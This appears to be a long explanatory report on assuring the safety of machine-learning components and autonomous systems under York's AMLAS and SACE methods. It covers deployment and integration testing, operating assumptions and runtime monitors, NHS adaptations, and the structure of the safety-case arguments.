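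The article is not entirely consistent, because in their overview of the six stages Paterson and colleagues still describe Stage 6 as determining whether the component will continue to meet system-level safety requirements in the operational system. A car maker that works from the 2021 guidance could expect its supplier to test the vehicle, while the supplier, following the article, has no plan to do so. Their contract should specify which of the two documents they are using and who will test the complete vehicle.

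### How the NHS adapts the stage

Hospitals have a similar division, since one organisation often builds the software and another uses it. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues examined how AMLAS would work in this setting in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (2022). They held three one-hour online workshops with each of two manufacturers. One makes software that acts as a second reader of mammograms alongside a radiologist. The other identifies patients at high risk of needing unplanned care, and its own staff then coach them.

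Laher and colleagues noted that AMLAS has no explicit role for the deploying organisation in Stage 6, although it is flexible enough to include one. They argue that a manufacturer and the organisation where its software is installed share responsibility for deploying it safely. The mammogram company already involves the hospital's clinicians in a phased deployment and tells the hospital to complete DCB0160, the NHS safety standard for organisations that deploy health IT. The company follows DCB0129, the matching standard for manufacturers.

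The mammogram company also runs its current model at each new site and, if necessary, calibrates it with data from that site. In AMLAS terms, each hospital is a new deployment and needs its own integration tests. Calibration can change the behaviour that the team verified, so the team may need to renew some of its evidence. The images used for calibration cannot also serve as an independent test. The company freezes the model at deployment, and a multidisciplinary team has to approve any later change that would affect the system safety requirements.

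The workshops also revealed a problem that starts well before Stage 6. Neither manufacturer explicitly derived its ML safety requirements from system hazards, and both judged safety mostly by performance metrics. Such a company can compare its performance across hospitals, but it has no separate statement of what patient safety requires at each one. The University of York nevertheless says the appraisal showed that AMLAS aligns closely with actual practice. The evidence is limited for both conclusions because it comes from only two manufacturers. Their staff co-wrote the paper, as did Ibrahim Habli, who also co-wrote AMLAS.

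The review led to further guidance from the body that ran national IT for the health service in England. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, last edited in February 2023, is meant for use alongside AMLAS. It makes several additions that bear on Stage 6:

- Clinicians help to write the operational scenarios, which become specific healthcare use cases.
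- Clinicians also help to judge, during integration testing, whether the system meets its safety requirements in clinical practice.
- The manufacturer and the hospital agree who is responsible for integration, monitoring and later changes. If a manufacturer claims that it can integrate and monitor the software without the hospital's input, someone should ask for clear evidence.
- The manufacturer defines the intended use and its limits from the outset, so that nobody gradually extends the software to other tasks.

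Clinicians' knowledge matters most where people take over from the software. For example, the mammogram software does not process images it cannot read, so a useful scenario would check that a second radiologist reads them. An accuracy test would leave these images out because the software gives no result to score.

NHS Digital wrote these additions using the labels from the 2021 version of Stage 6. It recommends involving clinicians in Activity 16 (the integration tests) and artefact EE (the operational scenarios). In the 2025 article, Activity 16 is the validation of the deployment platform and artefact EE is the platform's specification, so a team that combined these additions with the 2025 article without checking the labels would have clinicians reviewing processors and software libraries. A hospital supplier that prefers the 2025 article would have to add the scenarios to its integration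 test plan and involve the clinicians in Activity 17.

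## How are operating assumptions recorded and monitored?

Integration tests show how a product behaves in the conditions that the engineers tried. In use it will meet other conditions, and the evidence about the model may not apply to them. An operating assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to apply. For a car's pedestrian detector, the assumptions might include these:

- The camera is the same type, in the same position, as the one that took the training images.
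- The onboard computer and its software libraries are the ones that the team tested.
- It is daylight.
- The streets, people and weather are broadly like those in the training data, in similar proportions. Engineers call this an assumption about the distribution of inputs.

These conditions change at different speeds. The computer and its libraries change only when someone replaces or updates them, so engineers can check them at installation and after each change. Light can fade in minutes, so the car has to measure it continuously. The mix of people on the streets may take years to change, so no single journey would reveal the shift.

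### Two logs

Under the 2021 guidance, assumptions belong in the descriptions of the system and its environment that the team wrote in Stage 1, not in a separate document. Hawkins and colleagues require the team to monitor the key assumptions throughout operation and to have a way of reducing the risk if one fails. The erroneous behaviour log from Stage 6 records errors rather than assumptions. It includes both the errors that the team predicts and those that the system finds in use by monitoring the model's outputs and internal states.

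In the 2025 article, Paterson and colleagues replace it with the deployment assumptions log, which records both the assumptions and the strategies for detecting that the component is operating outside its safe scope. The invented entries below show how the two logs differ.

| Situation | Erroneous behaviour log (2021) | Deployment assumptions log (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Nightfall | Detector misses people in dark coats; car hands over to the driver | Light stays above a set level |
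| Person passes behind a van | Detection lapses for a few frames; tracking software keeps the person's position | No entry |
| Library update | No entry, unless someone predicts a specific error | Library is the version used in testing |

The van is not in the second log because a model can make mistakes even when every assumption holds. The library is not in the first log because an assumption can fail without causing an error the team foresaw. A team that keeps both logs can link them so that each assumption has a monitor and each monitor has a response.

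Neither log helps with an assumption that nobody thought to write down. Paterson and colleagues suggest using the deployment assumptions log as evidence that the monitoring requirements are complete and correct. The log can show that every listed assumption has a monitor, but showing that the list is complete would take other evidence, such as an independent review.

### The daylight-only detector

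In an example from the 2021 guidance, a team develops a pedestrian detector on the assumption that it will be used in daylight, and the evidence covers only those conditions. The car therefore monitors the light level and hands control back to a human driver if the light falls below a limit set in the description of the environment.

A light sensor only roughly measures the conditions that affect the detector. If a low sun shines straight into the camera, the reading is high but the image may be useless. A pedestrian may also be standing in deep shade under a bridge on a bright day. The team would need to cover such cases with other monitors or include them in its verification data.

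Even for darkness, the protection is incomplete. Suppose that 2 per cent of driving takes place in the dark and that the monitor catches 95 per cent of it (both figures are invented). The share of driving that is dark and undetected is

0.02 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.001

or 0.1 per cent, which is one hour in every thousand. During that hour the detector may still find most pedestrians, but the team has no evidence of how many.

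The calculation leaves out the handover to the driver. In SACE, York's guidance for whole autonomous systems, Hawkins and colleagues report that a driver can take around 35 seconds to stabilise an autonomous car's lateral control. At 50 km/h the car travels almost 500 metres in that time. How much the handover adds depends on how often darkness begins. The table assumes that the monitor misses 5 per cent of dark spells completely and detects the rest at once.

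| In 1,000 hours of driving | Evening drives of 30 minutes | Tunnels of 1 minute |
|---|---|---|
| Dark spells | 40 | 1,200 |
| Time in missed spells | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Handover time in the other spells | 22 minutes | 11 hours |
| Total unprotected | 1.4 hours (0.14%) | 12 hours (1.2%) |

A better light sensor would hardly help with tunnels, because nearly all the unprotected time comes from the handover. The car would need earlier warning, for instance from a map of tunnel locations. At dusk the light fades gradually, so the team can start the handover at a higher light level than the lowest one at which it verified the detector, though this means drivers have to take over more often than strictly necessary.

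### Monitoring inputs, confidence and outputs

Most assumptions are harder to measure than light. Hawkins and colleagues suggest several general methods in the 2021 guidance, and each can miss errors.

Input monitoring uses statistics to check whether inputs are close to the training data. For example, software might reduce each image to a few hundred numbers and raise an alarm if those numbers are far from those of every training image. This can detect snow or a cracked lens, but not an ordinary-looking image that the model gets wrong.

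A check on single images can also miss a change in the mix of road users. Suppose a detector misses 2 per cent of walkers and 20 per cent of cyclists (invented figures). In a town where 5 per cent of these road users are cyclists, it misses 2.9 per cent overall. Where 40 per cent are cyclists, it misses 9.2 per cent, even though no single image looks unusual. Someone has to collect statistics over many journeys to notice the change.

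The second source is the model's confidence score, and the system can respond when the score is low. But a network can give a wrong prediction a high score. An object detector also scores only the boxes it draws, so a pedestrian it misses altogether has no score.

Output monitoring compares the model's results over time or with another source. Comparing results over time can reveal an error when a detected pedestrian disappears from the middle of the road, but it misses errors that stay the same from frame to frame, such as a pedestrian the detector never found.

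*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) shows how large this last problem can be. It studies an uncrewed aircraft that must stay within 2 metres of the runway centreline as it taxis. A neural network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it, and a conventional controller steers.

The simplest monitor would raise an alarm whenever the network's estimated distance from the centre line reached 2 metres. Asaadi and colleagues built a second model to compare with this monitor. It combines the network's estimates with a separate classifier's judgement of the image, a check for unusual images, and the aircraft's likely position a moment earlier. From these it calculates the probability that the aircraft is in each of nine bands across the runway, now and over about the next two seconds.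 If the probability that the aircraft is 2 metres or more from the centre line reaches 30 per cent, the model stops classing the taxiing as assured. The system turns the result into a command to stop, slow down or continue.

Both monitors were tested in a flight simulator, with two networks trained on different images and in conditions new to the networks and to the second model.

| Network and test condition | Real violations caught by the network's own estimate | Real violations caught by the second model | False alarms from the second model |
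|---|---|---|---|
| First, clear, 7:30 am | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| First, clear, 10:15 am | 87% | 100% | 0% |
| First, overcast, 7:30 am | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Second, overcast, 12:15 pm | 1% | 99% | 20% |
| Second, clear, 11:45 am | 20% | 80% | 2% |

In the fourth row, the aircraft was too far from the line and the network almost never detected this. An online check that relied on the network's estimate would have reported good performance. The second model caught nearly all of these cases, but it also raised an alarm in a fifth of the cases where the aircraft was in the right place. Because too many needless stops would make the aircraft useless, Asaadi and colleagues used their industrial partners' engineering judgement to set the 30 per cent threshold.

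They say they are only cautiously optimistic, which seems right. All the results come from simulated taxiing at constant speed, and both models depend on the same camera, so a dirty lens could cause errors in both. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a more varied design for a similar task, with separate monitors based on inertial sensors, GPS and computer vision, and another for the network's confidence. The software selects the monitor with the highest confidence estimate, then commands the aircraft to halt, slow down or continue as normal.

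### Online and offline monitoring

In their 2025 article, Paterson and colleagues divide monitoring into online and offline. Online monitoring checks whether the ML component is meeting its safety requirements while the product is running. If it is not, the system must recover, for example by switching to another component or mode. Offline monitoring looks for changes in the surroundings or the organisation that make the requirements themselves unsuitable.

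Online monitoring is difficult because a car on the road has no labelled images to check its detector against. For the stop-sign requirement SR1 (correct detection in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres), software could wait until the car has passed a sign, then count the frames in which the detector found it. This count would miss any sign that the detector never found, unless a map listed the signs. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how to monitor whether the requirements and evidence remain valid.

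Offline monitoring would deal with requirements that become too weak after deployment. Suppose the stop-sign detector may miss one sign in 200, and the city then doubles the number of signs. If the car should still miss no more signs per 1,000 miles, the detector can now miss only one in 400. Online monitoring finds nothing wrong because the detector is as good as before, but the original requirement is no longer strict enough. New hazards can also make a requirement too weak, as clinicians and engineers found with a prostate-cancer system that needed a new hazard analysis after deployment.

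Paterson and colleagues cite Denney and Pai's work on taxiing aircraft as an example of online monitoring. (The reference number leads to the prostate-cancer paper, but the description fits Denney and Pai's *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024).) The example fits only in part, because Denney and Pai's method updates the risk estimate between missions, which they distinguish from assessing risk during a mission. Their earlier work with Asaadi is closer to online monitoring in York's sense.

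Denney and Pai are concerned about practical drift, where people gradually relax safety measures to improve performance. Nothing bad happens, so nobody notices that the risk has grown. They compare it to driving at the speed of traffic when everyone is speeding. The traditional approach does not deal well with this. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes that approach as static, because it assumes that an argument which needs updating after operation was invalid to begin with.

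To detect drift, Denney and Pai attach safety indicators to the parts of a safety case. Each indicator consists of a metric, a threshold and an exposure, which is the amount of use over which the metric is counted. For example, one indicator sets a limit of one sideways runway overrun in a million taxi operations. Overruns are too rare to give early warning, so they also define indicators for the barriers meant to prevent them. These barriers include switching to a backup controller, disengaging the ML-based perception when it is unreliable, and emergency braking once the aircraft has strayed too far.

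Their worked example uses invented numbers for a wet runway at dusk:

1. In 32 flight tests, perception failover works 24 times, so its estimated reliability is 24 ÷ 32 = 0.75.
2. They set an indicator of at most 2 failures in 10 taxi operations.
3. To keep the runway moving, the operator lets the aircraft stray further before the failover acts. It then fails on 4 of 10 operations, which breaks the limit.
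4. Pooling tests and operations gives a new reliability of (24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10), or about 0.71.
5. The four failures also imply that the runway markings were obscured more often than expected, which raises that probability from 0.05 to 0.067.
6. The estimated probability of an overrun rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, a ratio of 1.49.

The risk category remains "low", so reviewers who checked only the category would see no change. When the operator also relaxes emergency braking, the estimate rises to 24 in 100,000, about 15 times the starting value and above the approved level, even if no aircraft has left the runway.

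The method is promising because it measures the weakening of a barrier before an accident happens. However, if the failover's true reliability is 0.75, it would exceed the limit of 2 failures in 10 almost half the time by chance, so the indicator would often raise an alarm when nothing had changed. Step 4 counts the other six operations as successes, but step 5 treats the markings as visible in those six, so the failover may not have been needed. If it was needed only four times, it failed every time, and the pooled reliability is 24 ÷ 36, or 0.67. Even the starting estimate of 1.6 in 100,000 is above the target of 1 in 100,000 that Denney and Pai derive for a context covering a tenth of all operations.

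These faults are in an illustration, and an operator could correct them by counting each time the barrier had to act. But Denney and Pai report no results from aircraft in service. They have a preliminary version in AdvoCATE, their safety-case software, which imports data from simulations or sensors and marks each indicator green or red.

### When the system leaves its defined context

A monitor is useful only if the system has a safe response. The 2021 guidance offers examples, such as handing over to a driver, but Stage 7 of SACE treats the subject in much more detail. Its starting point is the operational domain model, a description of the conditions in which the system may operate autonomously. Hawkins and colleagues list six ways in which a system can end up operating autonomously outside them:

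- Conditions change suddenly, as when a car meets a flash flood.
- The system fails to recognise the boundary.
- The boundary is vague or has moved. A farm robot that may work in rain but not snow has to decide what to do in sleet.
- The system recognises the boundary too late.
- It recognises the boundary but has nobody, and no other function, to hand over to.
- It takes too long to leave autonomous mode.

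Under SACE, engineers first have to show that the system can recognise the boundary of its operating conditions. The system often has to use a substitute measurement. In one example, a car may drive itself only up to a certain intensity of rain, which it judges using the sensor that controls the windscreen wipers. The wipers switch to their fast setting before the rain reaches the limit, so the car gets an early signal. Engineers can also build in a margin. A drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h, with gusts of up to 20 km/h, might treat 12 km/h as its wind limit to allow for noisy or delayed readings.

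Near the boundary, small changes can make a system switch rapidly in and out of autonomous mode. To prevent this, the system can continue to treat itself as outside the boundary for a minimum period. In the daylight-only car, the driver would keep control for some minutes after the light improved, instead of handing it over and taking it back at every gap in the clouds.

A system can recognise its operating boundary perfectly and still be unsafe if the boundary is in the wrong place. SACE illustrates how a boundary can depend on several conditions at once with a car that can drive through fog only by day, below 60 mph, and with at least 10 metres of visibility. At almost 60 mph, the car would cover those 10 metres in less than half a second, far too little time to stop, so a real car that used these figures could crash while staying within its boundary.

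The second task is to examine the transitions. The system can be inside or outside the domain, and autonomous or not, which gives four states and twelve moves between them. Hawkins and colleagues treat turning on autonomous mode outside the domain as a system error that should never happen. Leaving the domain while still autonomous carries more risk, and the time spent outside should be brief. Handing control to a person is safe only if that person takes over successfully and in time. Hawkins and colleagues describe an autonomous ship that might repeatedly hand control to its crew as its channel narrows and widens. The ship could avoid some of these handovers by choosing a wider route.

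Next, the team defines a minimum-risk strategy for when the system is outside its domain. A submersible that has sunk too deep can return to its domain by rising, but a car in a storm cannot change the weather. A satellite that loses contact with the ground goes into a safe mode, pointing its solar panels at the sun and listening for commands. For a daylight-only car whose driver does not respond, a reasonable strategy might be to slow down and stop somewhere safe. The team would have to verify that the car can do this in the dark without relying on the pedestrian detector.

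Handing over to a person is itself risky. Besides the 35 seconds, Hawkins and colleagues point out that people are poor at monitoring a system that rarely needs them and lose skill through lack of practice. The request to take over also tends to come in difficult conditions. For example, a driver who has let the car do all the daytime driving would take over at dusk, in the rain, with less recent practice than someone who drives every day. A person who misunderstands what the system is doing may override it when it is behaving safely, and confusion about who is in control can cause further errors.

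The team must also document which risks the people affected are prepared to accept. For a car, those people are the occupants and other road users, whom the engineers deciding whether the risk is acceptable may never meet. The team then verifies that the system carries out the strategy.

SACE covers only work done before the system enters service and leaves managing safety in operation to other guidance. The 2025 article describes a York framework for assurance throughout a component's life as still in progress. A manufacturer that follows both documents can design monitors and test its minimum-risk strategy, but it still has to decide for itself who examines the monitoring data each month and which results would be bad enough to take the cars off the road.

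## How does the written argument link model evidence to system safety?

Test results and logs become a safety case only when an argument connects them to a claim. In AMLAS, the argument is a tree of claims in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with a claim about the ML component at the top and evidence mostly about the ML model at the bottom. A reviewer can check any step in between by assuming that the lower claims are all true and looking for a way the upper claim could still be false.

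### From the top claim to the test report

The patterns for Stages 1, 2 and 5 contain the same claims in the 2021 guidance and the 2025 article. The top claim, G1.1, is that the ML component satisfies its allocated safety requirements in the defined environment. Context boxes beside it refer to the descriptions of the environment, system and component, and to the list of allocated requirements. If the manufacturer moves the camera or sells the car in another country, G1.1 becomes a different claim and the team has to argue for it again.

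Below G1.1, strategy S1.1 splits the argument into development and deployment. For the stop-sign detector in the 2025 article, the development branch runs down from G1.1 like this:

1. G1.1: The detector satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3 (the limits on missed signs, false detections and position errors) in the defined environment.
2. G2.1: The model, as developed, satisfies the same three requirements.
3. G2.2: The model satisfies its ML safety requirements, MLR1 (a mean average precision of at least 0.90) and MLR2 (the same score in a range of conditions).
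4. G2.4: The model satisfies its performance requirements, which here means MLR1. A matching claim, G2.5, covers robustness and MLR2.
5. G5.1: The model satisfies MLR1. If there were several performance requirements, each would have its own G5.1.
6. G5.3: The model satisfies MLR1 on the verification images.
7. G5.5: The test results show a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

The test report is the evidence for G5.5. A team can also support G5.1 with a mathematical proof about the model (G5.4), either instead of or alongside the tests, and has to justify its choice in box J5.1. Another claim beside G2.2, G2.3, is that the ML safety requirements are a valid translation of the allocated safety requirements. The evidence for G2.3 comes from expert review or simulation.

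The arguments from Stages 3 and 4, about data and learning, join the tree at the side, at black squares called assurance claim points, which mark where the reader needs extra reasons for confidence. Hawkins and colleagues explain that the verification evidence shows whether the model meets its requirements, but that, as with ordinary software, the team should also show that it used a sound process. Good data management therefore makes a good test result less likely to be a fluke, though it does not itself show that the detector finds stop signs.

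### Where the development branch can fail

The lowest steps of the argument infer from "the model passed on these images" that "the model satisfies the requirement". This inference depends on G5.9, the claim that the test data is sufficient. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance. Testers try it at evenly spaced values of temperature, humidity and precipitation, and it is safe at all but three points. They may then need more data around those points to find out exactly when it fails. With slightly different spacing, they might have missed all three points, and the same network would have passed.

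The steps also depend on G5.6, the claim that the test platform sufficiently represents the one in the product. If the developers test on a workstation but the car runs a compressed version of the model, G5.5 can be true while G5.1 is false for the model in the car. Hawkins and colleagues require evidence for G5.6 but do not develop the claim further. The best evidence would come from rerunning the verification tests on the car's own computer, a step the 2025 article includes in Stage 6.

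A proof leaves no gaps between test points, but it applies only to the property that the team wrote down. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a proof may show that a network's answer for one image stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 0.06, which does little to show how the network copes with rain. They also describe a collision-avoidance network that gives steering advice to uncrewed aircraft. A proof showed that its alerting regions were uniform and free of inconsistent alerts, but a network that gave the same bad advice throughout a region could also have that property. The team must explain in justification J5.2 why the proven property captures the intent of the requirement.

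The proof also depends on G5.8, the claim that the mathematical description sufficiently represents the model and its surroundings. For example, a proof might treat fog as an even grey layer over the image, but real fog hides distant signs more than near ones. The 2021 guidance does not develop G5.8 further either, and the 2025 pattern has no evidence box under G5.6 or G5.8. G5.6 and G5.8 are probably the hardest claims in Stage 5 to support, so a reviewer should look at them first.

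The step from the separate G5.1 claims up to G2.2 is the safest in the branch, because a model that satisfies each ML safety requirement satisfies them all. It fails if the evidence comes from different models. Suppose the team tests performance, retrains the model to cope better with fog, and then tests only robustness. Both reports record a pass, but no single version of the model has passed both tests. The reader can check for this by comparing the model version in each report with the one in the context box beside G2.2.

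The step from G2.2 to G2.1 relies on the translation of the requirements. The step fails in the stop-sign example because a detector can reach a mean average precision of 0.90 and still violate any of the three allocated requirements.

G2.1 is also broader than its evidence. It covers all the allocated requirements, including those, such as response time, that the team lists in J2.1 as ones the model cannot meet alone. Someone who reads only the claims would think the model had met the time limit. A clearer argument would limit G2.1 to the requirements the model can meet by itself and move the others to the deployment branch as claims with their own evidence.

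### The deployment branch in the 2021 guidance

In both accounts, the deployment branch starts from G6.1, the claim that the component, once deployed in the system, satisfies the allocated requirements. Hawkins and colleagues divide this into integration and operation:

- G6.2: The component satisfies the requirements in all the defined operating scenarios once it is part of the system.
  - G6.4: The integration test results show this.
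  - G6.5: Any simulations sufficiently represent the operational system.
- G6.3: The component satisfies the requirements throughout operation.
  - G6.6: The design of the system ensures this.
    - G6.8: The system sufficiently monitors erroneous inputs, outputs and assumptions.
    - G6.9: The system responds to them acceptably.
  - G6.7: The component's behaviour in operation satisfies the requirements.

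G6.2 applies only to the scenarios that the team defined. If all of them involve adults walking across the road, G6.2 can be true of a detector that misses children on scooters, which would make G6.1 false. To guard against this, the team explains in justification J6.1 how it chose scenarios that represent real situations of interest. A strong J6.1 would trace each scenario to a hazard and an operating condition, so that a reviewer could see which combinations of the two have no scenario.

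G6.5 is worded too narrowly. Activity 16 requires confidence that the simulator represents the actual operating environment, but G6.5 mentions only the system. If a simulator reproduced the car's braking and camera perfectly but its streets were much emptier than real ones, G6.5 would be true even though the simulated tests would be too easy.

The 2021 pattern for Stage 6 also contains no evidence boxes. The integration test results appear as context, which in GSN helps to define a claim but does not support it. A team using the pattern should put the results under G6.4 as evidence.

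On the operation side, G6.8 and G6.9 depend on the team's list of erroneous behaviour, so an error that nobody predicted may have neither a monitor nor a response. Justification J6.2 must explain why the list is good enough, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest using the system safety analysis for this. G6.8 and G6.9 can also be reasonable separately but inadequate together, because the pattern has no claim about the total time needed to detect an error and respond to it. For example, a monitor that notices a blocked camera within two seconds and a car that needs three seconds to stop may each be acceptable, but the car could then take up to five seconds to stop after the camera is blocked.

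G6.7 is a claim about observed behaviour in operation, which the team cannot observe before release. Hawkins and colleagues write that a complete safety case would need argument and evidence for operation, and refer readers to York's online *Body of Knowledge*. Trials and shadow deployments can provide some evidence in advance, limited by how the team ran them. For the rest, the team should mark the claim with GSN's diamond for unfinished parts of an argument and set a date for completing it. Otherwise, the people who approve the release may assume the evidence already exists.

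### The deployment branch in the 2025 article

Paterson and colleagues keep G6.1 but replace everything below it. Their strategy argues over testing and monitoring, with three main claims:

- G6.2: Differences between the real platform and the one assumed in development do not compromise the allocated requirements. The evidence is the deployment validation report.
- G6.3: Integration testing shows that the deployment is sufficient.
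  - G6.5: The tests are sufficient to show that the assumptions about the target system hold. The evidence is the test plan.
  - G6.6: The component passes the tests. The evidence is the test results.
- G6.4: A through-life assurance process will ensure that the team acceptably manages any violated assumptions during operation.

The claim numbers therefore mean different things in the two accounts.

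| Claim | 2021 guidance | 2025 article |
|---|---|---|
| G6.1 | Deployed component meets requirements | Same |
| G6.2 | Component meets requirements in all defined scenarios | Platform differences do no harm |
| G6.3 | Component meets requirements throughout operation | Integration testing shows deployment is sufficient |
| G6.4 | Test results show requirements met | Process manages violated assumptions |
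| G6.5 | Simulations represent the system | Tests are sufficient to check assumptions |
| G6.6 | System design keeps requirements met | Component passes the tests |
| G6.7 | Observed operation meets requirements | (none) |
| G6.8 | Monitoring is sufficient | (none) |
| G6.9 | Response is acceptable | (none) |

Even within the 2025 article, the same number can refer to different claims. G2.2 and G2.3 are claims about the model and its requirements in the Stage 2 pattern, but claims about data in the Stage 3 data pattern. A reference to any of these claims should include the stage and the account.

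The 2025 pattern's claim about platform differences is an improvement. The 2021 guidance instructs the team to check its hardware assumptions, but its Stage 6 pattern has no separate claim that the team has done so. However, the 2025 pattern drops the simulator claim, although a team that follows the article may still test in simulation. It also drops the explicit claims about monitoring and response. G6.4 covers only violated assumptions, so the 2025 pattern has no claim about errors that occur while every assumption holds, such as losing track of a pedestrian behind a van. The 2021 pattern covers these errors under G6.6.

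The two deployment branches differ more in how they support G6.1. In 2021, the claim under test is that the component meets its allocated requirements in a set of scenarios, whereas the lower claims in 2025 are mostly that deployment has made nothing worse. Suppose MLR1 was too weak, so that a model can satisfy it and still miss too many stop signs. Also suppose that the car's computer matches the one in the log, the tests on that computer repeat the earlier verification and give the same score, and all the assumptions hold. Every lower claim in the 2025 pattern can then be true while G6.1 is false, because the deployment branch has inherited the mistake from the development branch.

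Tests under the 2021 pattern are more likely to expose this mistake, because the team drives past real signs and counts the misses instead of relying on mean average precision. A team using the 2025 pattern can get the same protection by writing the limits in SR1, SR2 and SR3 into its integration test plan as expected outcomes.

G6.4 has no evidence box in the 2025 pattern, and it is a promise about what an organisation will do. Evidence for it could plausibly include the monitoring procedures, the names of the people responsible and the results of tests in which engineers deliberately violated an assumption. This evidence would not prove that the organisation will still follow its procedures in five years, so the claim needs periodic review.

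### What the finished argument concludes

G2.1 and G6.1 together support G1.1 at the top of the tree. If fully demonstrated, G6.1 would almost be enough by itself, because a deployed component that satisfies its allocated requirements has done what G1.1 requires. In practice, the evidence for G6.1 covers much less than the goal requires. A team can drive through a few hundred scenarios but test many thousands of images, so it needs the development branch to cover the conditions that the integration tests never reached.

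Both branches take the allocated requirements as given. Assumption A1.1 is that the system safety process has identified these requirements, and both accounts explain that it must have done so correctly. The box in the diagram omits "correctly", so someone who reads only the diagram could accept A1.1 for a list that looks complete but is wrong.

This is easy to overlook because the AMLAS team itself helps to allocate the requirements in Stage 1. If the team sets the detection distance for stop signs too short, the car cannot stop in time. Every claim in the AMLAS argument, including G1.1, can still be true, because the only false statement is the assumption.

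The prostate-cancer system that needed a new hazard analysis after deployment is a real example. Paterson and colleagues report that one of the new hazardous conditions was a correct positive classification with an under-annotated tissue map. Presumably the software recognised the cancer but marked too little of the tissue. A requirement for correct classification would not have covered this hazard, however good the evidence that the software met the requirement.

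The conclusion of the finished AMLAS argument for the stop-sign detector would therefore be that the detector, on its own computer and in the environment described, satisfies SR1 to SR3. The argument would not establish that these are the right requirements or that the car stops at stop signs. Both accounts call the result a safety case for the ML component, which is slightly misleading because G1.1 is a claim about meeting requirements. It becomes a claim about safety when the safety case for the whole car combines it with an argument that the requirements are correct and that the other parts of the car do what safety requires of them.

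Hawkins and colleagues deliberately put the correctness of the allocated requirements outside the ML argument because it belongs to the system safety process. Paterson and colleagues treat safety as a property of the whole system, so a safety claim makes sense only for a particular system, role and environment. They count the traceable path from system hazards to ML safety requirements as a strength of AMLAS. They also think developers too often ask whether a technology is safe, when it is only one of several interacting parts. For more complete assurance, they recommend combining AMLAS with guidance on the wider system, such as SACE or ISO 21448, a standard on the safety of road vehicles' intended functions.

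This is a sensible place to stop, because the people who build a detector often do not know enough about the brakes, the driver or the roads to argue for more. But it leaves important matters to others. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* includes the objection that approaches such as AMLAS help make an AI function trustworthy but do not fully address how clinicians and AI interact in a diagnosis. This is a fair description of G1.1. Engineers should already have allowed for the clinicians in the allocated requirements, but if they misjudge how clinicians will behave, the error is hidden in A1.1.

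The system's safety case therefore has to replace A1.1 with an argument. SACE, by Hawkins and colleagues, offers limited help with the last part of this argument because it covers requirements only down to the level of subsystems, such as a car's perception system. A team that uses both methods still has to show that the requirements on its detector follow from those on the perception system, which AMLAS assumes has already been done.

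## Who argues that the whole system is safe?

In York's scheme, the manufacturer of the complete product argues that the whole system is safe, using a method called SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments). An autonomous system here means one that can take decisions without direct human control. Richard Hawkins, SACE's lead author, explained in University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* (2022) that SACE sits above AMLAS and that the ML component's safety case fits into the system's safety case. This section follows version 1.1 of SACE, from 27 July 2026, except where it names version 1, from July 2022.

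SACE supplements ordinary safety engineering. Hawkins and colleagues assume that the manufacturer already has a system safety process for conventional hazards such as a battery fire. SACE covers the problems that arise when software makes the decisions.

### The top claim and the eight stages

The argument starts from claim G0, that the system "is sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life". Two claims support G0. G1 covers operation within the conditions the manufacturer has defined, and G7 covers operation outside them. The team supports G1 by claiming that it has sufficiently mitigated all the hazardous scenarios (G3), and supports G3 by claiming that its design satisfies the safe operating concept, a specification of safe behaviour (G4).

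The method does not define "sufficiently safe". Hawkins and colleagues assume that an acceptable definition exists, but nobody has settled on one for self-driving cars. They cite a UK Law Commission consultation that offered the public three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause accidents, or safer than the average driver. None won a majority. A manufacturer therefore has to choose a standard and defend it before G0 has a definite meaning.

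Several examples in SACE concern a driverless shuttle bus, which can illustrate the eight stages:

1. Operating context. The team defines what the shuttle does by itself, the conditions in which it may do so (the operational domain model) and the scenarios it will meet. In a pedestrian area, the model should list children and adults separately, because the differences between them affect safety.
2. Hazardous scenarios. The team works through the shuttle's decisions to find those that could lead to harm.
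3. Safe operating concept. The team specifies how the shuttle must behave to prevent that harm.
4. Safety requirements. Engineers divide the system's requirements among the parts of the design, level by level.
5. Design. They justify their main choices, such as backup sensors, and an independent person reviews the design.
6. Hazardous failures. They look for dangers that the design itself introduces. In one example, low, intense sunlight disrupts the cameras that measure the distance to the footpath, so the shuttle may drive too close to it.
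7. Operation outside the defined context, including handover to a person.
8. Verification. Engineers gather evidence that the shuttle and its parts meet their requirements.

The team ends each stage by filling in an argument pattern. It may return to an earlier stage because of something it finds later, for instance when a design review reveals a hazard that Stage 2 missed.

### The safe operating concept

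In Stage 2, a hazardous scenario combines what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it takes. For a robot following a planned path, one scenario is that an object lies ahead and the robot keeps its speed and direction. Hawkins and colleagues find such scenarios by tabulating whether the object is there, whether the robot has registered it, and what the robot could do next: carry on, slow down, go round it or stop.

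They treat what the robot has registered as a possible cause of the hazardous scenario, not as part of it. A robot that hits an object it failed to detect is in the same scenario as one that detected the object and drove on anyway. A perfect ML detector would remove only the first cause, so requirements on the detector cannot cover the whole scenario.

The safe operating concept from Stage 3 has up to three parts:

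- the chosen definition of "sufficiently safe";
- system safety requirements, which describe behaviour that someone could observe from outside the system;
- where necessary, reduced operating domains, which are tighter limits for particular circumstances.

One requirement for a car is to keep enough distance from the vehicle in front to react if that vehicle suddenly brakes. This requirement applies to the car as a whole, and the brakes and sensors get their own requirements later. For an insulin pump in intensive care, the concept may require that alarms not distract nurses unnecessarily from other tasks. A shuttle whose long-range sensors have failed might have a reduced operating domain, in which it could drive only slowly, using its short-range sensors to take the passengers somewhere safe.

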